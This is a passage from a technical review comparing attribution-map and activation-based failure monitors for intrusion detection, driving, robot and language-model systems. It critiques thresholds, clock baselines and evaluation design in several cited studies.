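E2D2 raises false alarms on 45% of normal windows, which is far too many for practical use. If the drift scores followed a Gaussian distribution and the threshold were exact, about 9% would exceed it. The threshold is probably too low because E2D2 calibrates it on only five windows, which also define the reference and so lie closer to it than later harmless windows do.

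### A small average effect

To measure how much each design choice matters, Nugraha and Bauschert averaged the results for each option and subtracted the worst average from the best:

| Design choice | Difference in F1 | Difference in AUC | Best option on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records to monitor | 0.130 | 0.122 | all records |
| Type of autoencoder | 0.039 | 0.014 | variational |
| Attribution method | 0.020 | 0.039 | Input×Gradient |
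| How to combine the shifts | 0.018 | 0.027 | average of the five largest |

The choice of which records to monitor affected F1 more than six times as much as the choice of attribution method. Monitoring only suspicious records worked worst. In harmless traffic, only about 25 of the 500 records in a window pass the 95th percentile, so the medians are noisy. Drift also changes the anomaly scores, and therefore which records the monitor selects.

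Nugraha and Bauschert don't report a separate F1 for SmoothGrad, but its average must be within 0.020 of Input×Gradient's, since the best and worst methods differ by 0.020. A difference that small could be due to chance, because they split each dataset into reference and test data only once.

The attribution method looks more important by AUC, where it ranks second among the design choices, than by F1. F1 depends on the threshold, and a badly placed threshold can hide a difference between two signals. Both figures are also averages over all the other design choices, including the two weaker selections of records, so the gap between attribution methods could be larger, or could reverse, in the configurations a developer would consider.

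### The best parts do not make the best monitor

Input×Gradient was the best attribution method on average, and taking the mean of five shifts was the best way to combine them. However, the configuration with the highest F1 used Integrated Gradients and the maximum shift, together with a variational autoencoder and all records.

This can happen when the effect of one choice depends on another. Here is an example with invented F1 scores:

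| | Average of five shifts | Largest shift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.763 | 0.757 | |

Input×Gradient has the best mean across scores, and the average of five has the best mean across attribution methods, but the highest single result comes from Integrated Gradients with the largest shift. A developer who chose the attribution method first, by its mean, and then the score would miss this combination. ThirdEye's ranking of its three scores may likewise hold only for SmoothGrad.

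### Against monitors without gradients

Nugraha and Bauschert compared E2D2 with four other drift detectors. PCA-CD monitors the principal components of the inputs, which are the directions in which the data vary most, and does not use the intrusion detector. The method based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the data's distribution has changed. ADWIN monitors a single number over time, and the fourth method measures the distance between old and new SHAP values.

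| Monitor | F1 | False alarms per 100 normal windows | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2D2, default | 0.746 | 44.6 | 0.874 |
| E2D2, best configuration | 0.802 | 45.3 | 0.857 |
| E2D2, best configuration with filtering | 0.848 | 29.6 | 0.857 |
| PCA-CD | 0.868 | 25.1 | 0.951 |
| SHAP distance | 0.810 | 29.7 | 0.895 |
| KL divergence | 0.801 | 23.3 | 0.929 |
| ADWIN | 0.706 | 53.7 | 0.869 |

With filtering, E2D2 signals an alarm only after three consecutive windows exceed 1.25 times the threshold. This raised its F1 to 0.848, still below PCA-CD's 0.868. The comparison is also biased in E2D2's favour, because Nugraha and Bauschert chose its configuration and filter based on how they performed on the test streams, and show no filtered results for the other detectors.

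The "best" configuration of E2D2 has the lowest AUC in the table, below that of the default configuration. Its ranking as best depends on the chosen threshold, which nearly half of the normal windows exceed. At that threshold it catches 95% of drifted windows, compared with 88% for the default, with about the same number of false alarms. Its lower AUC means that it separates drifted from normal windows less well at other thresholds, probably including the stricter ones that an operator would prefer.

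Better attributions also take longer to compute. Raw gradients and Input×Gradient each took about 0.3 seconds to process a stream, while Integrated Gradients took about 30 seconds. Nugraha and Bauschert don't report a time for SmoothGrad, but computing gradients for 20 noisy copies would take about 6 seconds at the raw gradient's speed.

The main advantage claimed for E2D2 is that it explains each alarm by listing the features that shifted most. One or two features accounted for 88% to 93% of the total shift. However, E2D2 keeps adding features until the list covers at least 80% of the shift, so this figure could not have been much lower.

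The lists were worse at naming the features that had changed. Their overlap with the five altered features, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list, was only 0.12 to 0.24. Short lists limit this score, since a list of two can't score above 0.40, but the altered attacks scored 0.12 with lists that averaged 1.6 features, so many of the named features must have been wrong. This can happen because an autoencoder rebuilds all features from one compressed code, so a change in one feature can raise the reconstruction error of another.

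These experiments show how well attributions reveal a change in traffic, but none of them measures whether the intrusion detector became less accurate, so they don't show how well attributions predict failure.

### Why images may be different

Traffic data with twenty columns is an easy case in which attribution methods can differ in few ways. If an autoencoder is made only of weighted sums, with no constant terms, its squared reconstruction error is a quadratic function of the input, so its gradient is linear. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noise, and when the noise is symmetric, the expected SmoothGrad map is identical to the raw gradient map.

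Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient also become equivalent once E2D2 divides each attribution by its normal variation. With one feature and an error of *x*², the gradient is 2*x*, so Input×Gradient gives 2*x*² and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives *x*². The division removes this factor of two, which reduces the four methods to two.

E2D2's autoencoders are nonlinear but small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Sarpong and Commey note that gradients in deep networks can look almost like white noise, and that the problem grows with depth. SmoothGrad was designed to remove such noise, but there may have been little to remove in networks this small.

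E2D2 also takes the median over up to 500 records. If the errors in individual attributions are independent and roughly normal, the median of 500 has an error about 18 times smaller than that of a single attribution. A car's monitor has one frame, or perhaps ten similar ones, so an attribution method that needs less averaging could have an advantage there.

Attribution methods also differ in spatial detail. All four methods in E2D2 give one value per column, but on images some methods give a value for every pixel and others only for coarse blocks. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) compares maps for a network that detects abnormal machine sounds from spectrograms, images that show how a sound's frequencies change over time. Integrated Gradients produced the finest patterns, while Grad-CAM spread low values over most of the spectrogram and missed short events.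 An alarm score that depends on a brief click showing up in the attributions would probably work with Integrated Gradients and fail with Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM can return an empty map, because its final ReLU sets every value to zero if the weighted sum is negative everywhere. In many vision transformers, a Grad-CAM map computed at the last layer is always zero. The classifier uses only one summary token from that layer, so the values for the image patches there don't affect the output, and their gradients are exactly zero.

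An empty map is dangerous in a monitor because it looks like a sign that nothing is wrong. ThirdEye's average score would be zero, and so would the change between two empty maps. If the software rescales the map, it may divide by zero and produce an invalid number. In most programming languages, an invalid number never counts as greater than a threshold, so it would not trigger an alarm. A monitor should treat an empty map as a fault and report it. Developers can also compute Grad-CAM at an earlier layer, or use a method made for transformers, such as *LeGrad* (Bousselham et al., 2025), which combines signals from all layers.

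### Maps that disagree

Different methods often give conflicting maps for the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. They called such conflict the disagreement problem. In the same study, 84% of practitioners said they had encountered conflicting explanations.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) found similar disagreement in images. They used 16 methods to compute maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between maps was 0.48 for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and 0.22 for the newer ConvNeXt-tiny.

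Nieradzik and colleagues also tried to establish which attribution method is best. A common test deletes pixels in the order of their attributions and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls, but an image with many blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data. To avoid this, they add a faint adversarial perturbation to the image and remove it pixel by pixel in the map's order. SmoothGrad ranked first of the 16 methods. However, they calculate the perturbation from the network's gradient, so its effect is strongest where the gradient is steep, which favours gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad.

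Methods that score best on deletion tests are often too slow to run in a car. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a search that repeatedly adds whichever image region raises the network's confidence most. With 64 regions, a full search takes about 2,000 forward passes per image. Faster versions exist, but the full search could still serve as an offline reference for checking maps from faster methods.

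Disagreement between attribution methods is a serious problem for a doctor who wants to know why a network made a diagnosis, but less of a problem for a monitor that compares SmoothGrad maps only with other SmoothGrad maps. Two methods can highlight different pixels and still give equally good warnings, if each method's maps follow a stable pattern during normal operation and that pattern changes before a failure.

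How well a method warns of failure depends on the size of the change in its alarm score relative to the score's ordinary variation. Suppose one method's score rises from 0.3 to 0.4 before a failure and normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, while another's rises from 0.3 to 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores are normally distributed, the first method has an AUC of 0.92 and the second 0.76, although the second's average change is three times as large.

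SmoothGrad may have an advantage here because it reduces ordinary variation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) measures how much a map can change when the input changes slightly. The value was 1.45 for raw gradients, 1.20 for Integrated Gradients and about 0.73 for SmoothGrad with 50 samples. Noise levels of 10% and 15% gave almost the same result. But the advantage disappears if smoothing also shrinks the change that precedes a failure, and these figures can't show whether that happens.

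### Stability depends on the method and the measure

A developer may want to know which network has the most stable maps, since its monitor would need less recalibration after an update. Elangovan and Ting (2026) show in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that the answer can depend on the attribution method.

Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. They made the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. To measure overlap, they marked the pixels above 0.2 in each map and divided the area marked in both maps by the area marked in at least one.

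| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The model with the most stable maps, measured by overlap, is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim of stability should either name its attribution method or rest on at least two methods that work differently.

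Their results support the even stronger conclusion that the choice of measure can change the ranking as much as the choice of attribution method, which fits the interaction in E2D2. They call ResNet50V2 unstable under both methods, but its maps have the highest correlation under both. Overlap depends heavily on how much of the image exceeds the cut-off. Two unrelated masks that each cover 80% of an image have an overlap of 0.67, while two that each cover 30% have 0.18. InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps, which have the highest overlap but the lowest correlation in the table, may simply cover a large area.

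### Maps that ignore the network

Some methods produce plausible maps that barely depend on the network. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the 2018 paper that also defined VarGrad. They randomized a trained network's weights, either one layer at a time or cumulatively across layers, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had no real pattern to learn.

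Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, failed the weight test because its maps mostly traced the edges in the image, whatever the weights were. If ThirdEye used guided backpropagation, it would in effect monitor the camera image, as SelfOracle does, and there would be little reason left to compute attributions.

VisualBackProp, which Mohseni and colleagues used for their driving monitor, ignores the layers after the convolutional ones, so it must fail part of the test. A monitor built on it could not directly detect a fault in those later layers.

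Sarpong and Commey stress that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient. For a monitor, it is also insufficient because the map may change while the alarm score stays the same, for instance if the high values move but their average does not. A developer should therefore apply the tests to the score as well as the map.

ThirdEye's experiments with faulty models come close to such a test, but those models also steered the car into unusual positions, so both the images and the weights changed. Running the original network and each damaged one on the same recording of a sunny lap would separate the two effects.

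### A fair comparison

A study could settle much of this by comparing attribution methods on the ThirdEye recordings. Attribution maps don't affect how the car drives, so researchers can compute new maps from the recorded frames without rerunning the simulator.

A comparison of attribution methods must use the same trained network for every method, because maps differ between networks even when predictions do not. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which covers 20 datasets, reports that 76.8% of the pairs of models that gave the same prediction differed in at least one of their three most influential features, and 8% shared none of the three. Maps also depend on how the network was trained. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained one network normally and another on adversarially perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 images that both networks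 classified correctly, the Gini index of the raw gradient maps, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution, was 0.49 for the first network and 0.68 for the second.

Researchers should repeat a comparison of attribution methods on several networks that differ only in their random starting weights, because the method that performs best may change from one network to another. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) found that such networks can have clearly different maps, even with SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

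Researchers should then test every method with every score, since the method and score that do best separately may not do best together. The software must apply the same rule for absolute values and rescaling to all maps. Sarpong and Commey suggest that researchers first confirm that the methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then compare their baselines, then measure each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation, and only then conclude that the methods truly disagree.

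The thresholds should give each attribution method the same measured false alarm rate. If a gamma fit gives SmoothGrad 8% false alarms and raw gradients 3%, the looser threshold alone will make SmoothGrad's recall look better. Researchers can set each threshold on some nominal laps, check it on others, and compare recall at the same measured rate, such as 1% and 5%. They should also count alarms during safe stretches of bad weather, which the ThirdEye studies did not report.

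SmoothGrad needs several runs because its maps vary with the random noise it adds. A reasonable design would try noise levels of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% with 5, 20 and 50 samples, and repeat each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 60 runs. If recall varies by three points between seeds, a two-point lead over raw gradients is weak evidence that SmoothGrad is better. Integrated Gradients needs a similar trial of baselines and step counts.

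Comparing SmoothGrad with the raw gradient can be unfair, because SmoothGrad has twelve combinations of settings to choose from and the raw gradient has none. Picking the best of the twelve on the test failures would favour SmoothGrad even if all twelve were equally good. The researchers should choose the settings on one set of laps and report results on another.

The ThirdEye recordings contain 349 failures, too few to detect small differences between methods. If a method catches 90% of them and the failures are independent, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. But failures in the same lap share the same weather or faulty network. If each of the 71 laps counts as one independent case, the standard error is 3.6 points. Comparing methods failure by failure would reduce this uncertainty, because they will mostly catch and miss the same failures.

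The study should also include baseline maps that are expected to give poor warnings. Nieradzik and colleagues used simple baseline maps to check whether their evaluation could detect bad attributions. For a driving monitor, good baselines are the output of an ordinary edge detector and maps from a network with random weights. If an edge detector warns of as many failures as SmoothGrad at the same false alarm rate, the warning comes from the camera image, and the monitor does not need gradients.

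## Monitors that read activations and outputs instead

A neural network produces thousands of internal values, called activations, on the way to every output. A monitor can use them with almost no extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. SmoothGrad needs separate passes for each noisy copy of the input, and the software has to keep every layer's activations in memory until the backward pass has used them.

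The difference in computing time matters most for the large vision-language-action models that now control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports 67 milliseconds per query for one such model, π0.5, on a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, SmoothGrad with 20 samples would take roughly four seconds without parallel processing, because it needs the equivalent of about 60 forward passes. A weighted sum of about 2,000 activations takes a few hundredths of a millisecond.

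### Progress Probes

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, monitor π0.5 by estimating how much of its task is left. They record activations during successful demonstrations and label step *t* of a run of *T* steps with the remaining share, 1 − *t*/*T*. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, learns to predict that label. During operation, the alarm score is the probe's reading *r*(*t*) minus the share that would normally be left:

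*s*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

Here *μ* is the average length of a successful run. If *μ* is 100 steps, 0.40 of the task should be left at step 60. A robot that is still fumbling with its first object might get a reading of 0.65, which gives a score of 0.25. The threshold comes from successful runs, so the method needs no examples of failure.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, and half of the runs were failures. They marked by hand when each failure began, to compare failing steps with normal ones.

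| Monitor | What it uses | Trained on failures | AUC per run | AUC per step | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | activations | no | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.026 ms |
| FAIL-Detect | activations | no | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.17 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | activations | yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | camera images | yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | 550 ms |

FAIL-Detect measures how unusual the activations are compared with those from successful runs. SAFE-MLP is a small classifier, and Robometer is a four-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video. The probe is the fastest of the four but the worst at telling failing steps from normal ones.

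In 120 runs of six other tasks on a real robot arm, the probe had the highest reported AUC per step, 0.78. That lead is uncertain because the reported averages don't match the results printed for each task. The probe's printed results average 0.72, though they would average exactly 0.78 if the 0.26 for pouring coffee beans is a misprint for 0.62. FAIL-Detect's results average 0.76, but the table gives 0.69.

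The probe also warns late. At a 5% false alarm rate in simulation, it had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. It starts slowly because the score at step *t* cannot be much more than *t*/*μ*, given that the reading should not exceed 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm does not sound until about 30% of the usual time has passed, even if the robot drops its object at once.

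Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0.5, which had no robot training. It reached an AUC of 0.88, against 0.93 for the π0.5 probe in the same comparison. Robot training helped, but much of the warning was available without access to the network in control, as with the ensembles that outperformed ThirdEye.

### ReAP and the risk of a planned movement

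ReAP doesn't use the policy's activations at all. It takes the camera images and the movements that the policy proposes, and has two parts:

- A detector condenses the current image into a short list of numbers and turns them into a risk score. Liu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs.
- A predictor takes the same numbers and the planned movements, and estimates what the numbers will be once the robot has carried out the plan. The detector's final layer then scores this predicted future.

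ReAP raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. For example, when a gripper is about to close beside a cup instead of around it, the current image looks normal but the predicted one may not, so the warning can come before the robot moves.

Liu and colleagues score monitors by time-weighted accuracy, which averages the share of successful runs without a false alarm and the credit for failed runs. An alarm 40% of the way through a failed run earns 0.6, and a missed failure earns 0. A monitor that never sounds scores 0.5, and so does one that sounds at the start of every run.

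| Policy and simulated tasks | ReAP | ReAP's detector alone | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.701 | 0.671 | 0.622 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.780 | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.701 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.578 |

Adding the predictor raised the score by only one to three points. But the predictor does use the planned movements. Its own score on OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when Liu and colleagues gave it movements from a different run of the same task.

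On a real robot, ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy for stacking plates (0.818) and picking up cubes (0.718), but SAFE-MLP did better at folding cloth (0.624 to ReAP's 0.603). The predictor added 14 milliseconds to each 67-millisecond query, and the detector alone takes about 10 milliseconds. STAC, which samples several plans and checks whether they agree, took 224 milliseconds, including the policy's own computation.

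### What a clock can earn

Robot experiments often stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time is up. If an alarm at any step counts as predicting failure, a monitor can score well by tracking only elapsed time. Suppose every success takes fewer than 40 steps and every failure runs to 60. An alarm that always sounds at step 40 catches every failure with no false alarms, even though it uses no camera images.

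Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, audited published failure detectors for this effect. They use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm, which is 0.5 for a useless monitor. The best that any clock can achieve follows from the run lengths alone:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + *D*)

*D* is the largest gap at any step between the share of successful runs that have ended and the share of failed runs that have ended. If the gap is widest at step 40, when 90% of successful runs but only 10% of failed runs have ended, *D* is 0.8 and a clock can reach at most 0.90. This ceiling was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs that Li and colleagues examined.

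A ceiling shows only how a well-chosen clock could perform, so Li and colleagues also ran a clock through each detector's own procedure, with the same calibration runs and alarm rule. As a further control, they compared only the runs still in progress at a fixed step. Those runs have all lasted equally long, so a clock scores exactly 0.5. The table shows the results for FIPER, a detector that combines how unfamiliar the images are with how uncertain the planned movements are.

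| Task | FIPER, whole run | Clock, whole run | FIPER, a quarter of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. In PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, every failed run lasted the full 38 steps. A quarter of the way through a run, FIPER did little better than guessing.

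To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new runs with the GR00T policy and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when all runs had the same length and 0.965 when successful runs stopped early.

Time-weighted accuracy gives some protection, because a clock has to wait and so scores low. The calibrated clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on that measure. This is reassuring for ReAP, but its main comparison with eight other methods doesn't include a clock, and a better-timed clock could have beaten FIPER on two tasks.

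Progress Probes are more exposed, because their alarm score includes elapsed time. Suppose *μ* is 100 and a broken probe always outputs 0.5. A run that succeeds at step 100 has a peak score of 0.5, and a failed run that lasts 200 steps has a peak score of 1.5. If runs stop at success, the broken probe could separate successful runs from failed ones perfectly. The AUC per step has a similar weakness, since failing steps come late in a run. Bhardwaj and colleagues report no result for elapsed time alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.909 comes from the activations.

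In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in other robot tests. Counting steps gave an AUC of 1.000. A monitor that counts the steps since the arm's last noticeable movement fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when they compared only the early part of each run.

They also calculated whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the response is to stop and start again. In one set of tests, 14% of runs failed, or about one for every 6.3 successes. Under their assumptions, stopping a doomed run at the very beginning would save the equivalent of 0.23 resets, while a false alarm would waste about 1.2. A detector that caught every failure this early would break even at a false alarm rate of 0.23 / (1.2 × 6.3), or about 3%. At the 5% rate that many developers aim for, it would be worse than having no monitor. The 3% figure doesn't apply to driving, because a car crash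 is far worse than a wasted attempt, but developers of driving monitors could do the same calculation.

### The same controls for attribution monitors

ThirdEye's laps continued after a crash, so an alarm based only on elapsed time would not have the advantage it has in robot tests, but one based on the car's position on the track might. If DAVE-2 tends to leave the road at the same few bends, an alarm that sounds before those bends on every lap would catch many failures without using an image. Researchers could identify the dangerous bends from some laps and test this alarm on others. They could also compare passes through the same bend in the same weather, some of which end in a crash, which would be equivalent to comparing runs at a fixed step. If an attribution score differs between the passes that end in a crash and those that don't, it contains information about the failure itself.

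In the drift experiments with E2D2, the drift always began halfway through the stream, so a detector that ignored the data and simply reported drift from the midpoint on would have an F1 of about 1, well above E2D2's best. Starting the drift at random times and including streams without drift would remove this shortcut.

Li and colleagues also chose each detector's settings on one half of the runs and scored it on the other half. This lowered FIPER's time-weighted accuracy by 0.04 on average. The 2024 comparison of ThirdEye with ensembles lacked this safeguard.

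Their most demanding control tested what a monitor adds to information the robot already has. In 1,248 new runs, adding the camera image to a monitor that used elapsed time and the robot's own position and movements raised the AUC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. The equivalent control for ThirdEye, a comparison with the car's own motion, is missing.

### Attributions against activations in language models

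The clearest direct comparison of attributions with activations concerns language models, which sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, asked six models questions such as where a person was born. They trained a separate classifier on each of four signals, all taken as the model was about to write the first word of its answer:

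| Signal | Range of AUC |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients for the words of the question | 0.34 to 0.68 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Attention scores | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Activations | 0.64 to 0.82 |

Integrated Gradients was also the only signal that did not come free with the forward pass, since it took 50 steps per answer.

The attributions may contain more information than this comparison suggests. An AUC of 0.34 on about 2,000 test questions is far too low to be chance, and reversing that classifier's predictions would give 0.66, so something probably went wrong in training it. It was also a different kind of classifier from the others, because questions vary in length.

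Snyder and colleagues expected attributions to be scattered over the question when a model hallucinates, much as Stocco and colleagues expected before a crash. The attributions were slightly more scattered on general trivia but, on average, more concentrated on questions about a single topic, such as capital cities.

More recent work does better by choosing a task where it is clear what a normal attribution looks like. When a model answers from documents supplied with the question, its answer should depend on those documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces each sentence of an answer back to its sources with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules. Hallucinated sentences depended less on the documents and more on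 what the model had already written.

Hu and colleagues report that their detector performs better overall than rival methods, including a linear probe on activations. However, the detector feeds the text of the linked sentences to a second language model already trained to judge whether two passages agree. Part of the success may come from comparing the texts, with the attributions used only to select which ones to compare.

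*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids gradients. It measures how the probability of each word changes from layer to layer, and uses this to divide the probability among seven sources, such as the question, the documents and the model's stored knowledge. A noun that gets little of its probability from the documents is suspicious, while the same pattern is normal for "the". The method needs only one forward pass over the finished answer. Lu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on five language models, in a comparison that included activation probes.

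These two studies show that attributions can compete with activations when the expected pattern is known. Neither used SmoothGrad, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare gradient maps with activation probes on the same driving or robot failures.

### Saliency in a test car

Attribution maps can also come from the forward pass. *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes maps this way, built at RWTH Aachen University and installed in a research car. Its transformer network locates vehicles and pedestrians using cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage of processing. The system averages these weights over the network's layers to make a map.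 Beemelmanns and colleagues rejected Grad-CAM and SHAP as too slow for live use.

Attention weights don't measure how the output would change if the input changed, so Beemelmanns and colleagues checked the maps with a deletion test. They hid a growing share of the camera pixels and lidar points, starting with those that received the most attention, and then repeated the test starting with those that received the least. The table shows the average detection score as the hidden share rises from 0 to 100%. The intact network scores about 73.

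| Order of hiding | Most important parts first (lower is better) | Least important parts first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Attention | 12.2 | 65.7 |

Attention identified the important regions better than Grad-CAM did. The test doesn't show whether the maps become unusual before the network misses a pedestrian. It also used the version with cameras and lidar, while the car runs a retrained version with lidar only.

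In the car, each detection takes 24 milliseconds on average. The dashboard shows the detected objects, the attention map and the network's uncertainty about each object, which Beemelmanns and colleagues adjusted to match its actual error rate. They also display each sensor's share of the attention. They describe no threshold or alarm for any of these maps, so a person has to notice that something looks wrong, which is hard for a driver to do.

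### Attributions after the alarm

A signal that takes less computation could raise the alarm, and an attribution map could then show an engineer where to look. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so even with 180 alarms in that hour, computing one map per alarm would take 0.5% of the work of mapping every frame. Each map can take four seconds to compute if braking doesn't depend on it.

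The attribution map should explain the alarm score, not the network's output. If an ensemble raises an alarm because its members disagree about the steering angle, the map should use the gradient of their variance, not of the angle itself, to show which pixels affect the disagreement. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) does this for a linear probe that detects hallucinations, multiplying the gradient of the probe's score by the activations to estimate which parts of the language model raised the score.

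An engineer would need to interpret the attribution map for a Progress Probe carefully, because the elapsed-time term in the alarm score doesn't depend on the image and so has zero gradient. If the alarm sounds mainly because time is running out, the map still highlights some pixels, but they explain only the probe's reading.

A map can save time if it quickly leads an engineer to a dirty lens or a broken sensor. It can also lead the engineer to the wrong place, as E2D2's lists of shifted features often did. Researchers can test this use by planting known faults and measuring how often, and how fast, engineers find them with and without the map.
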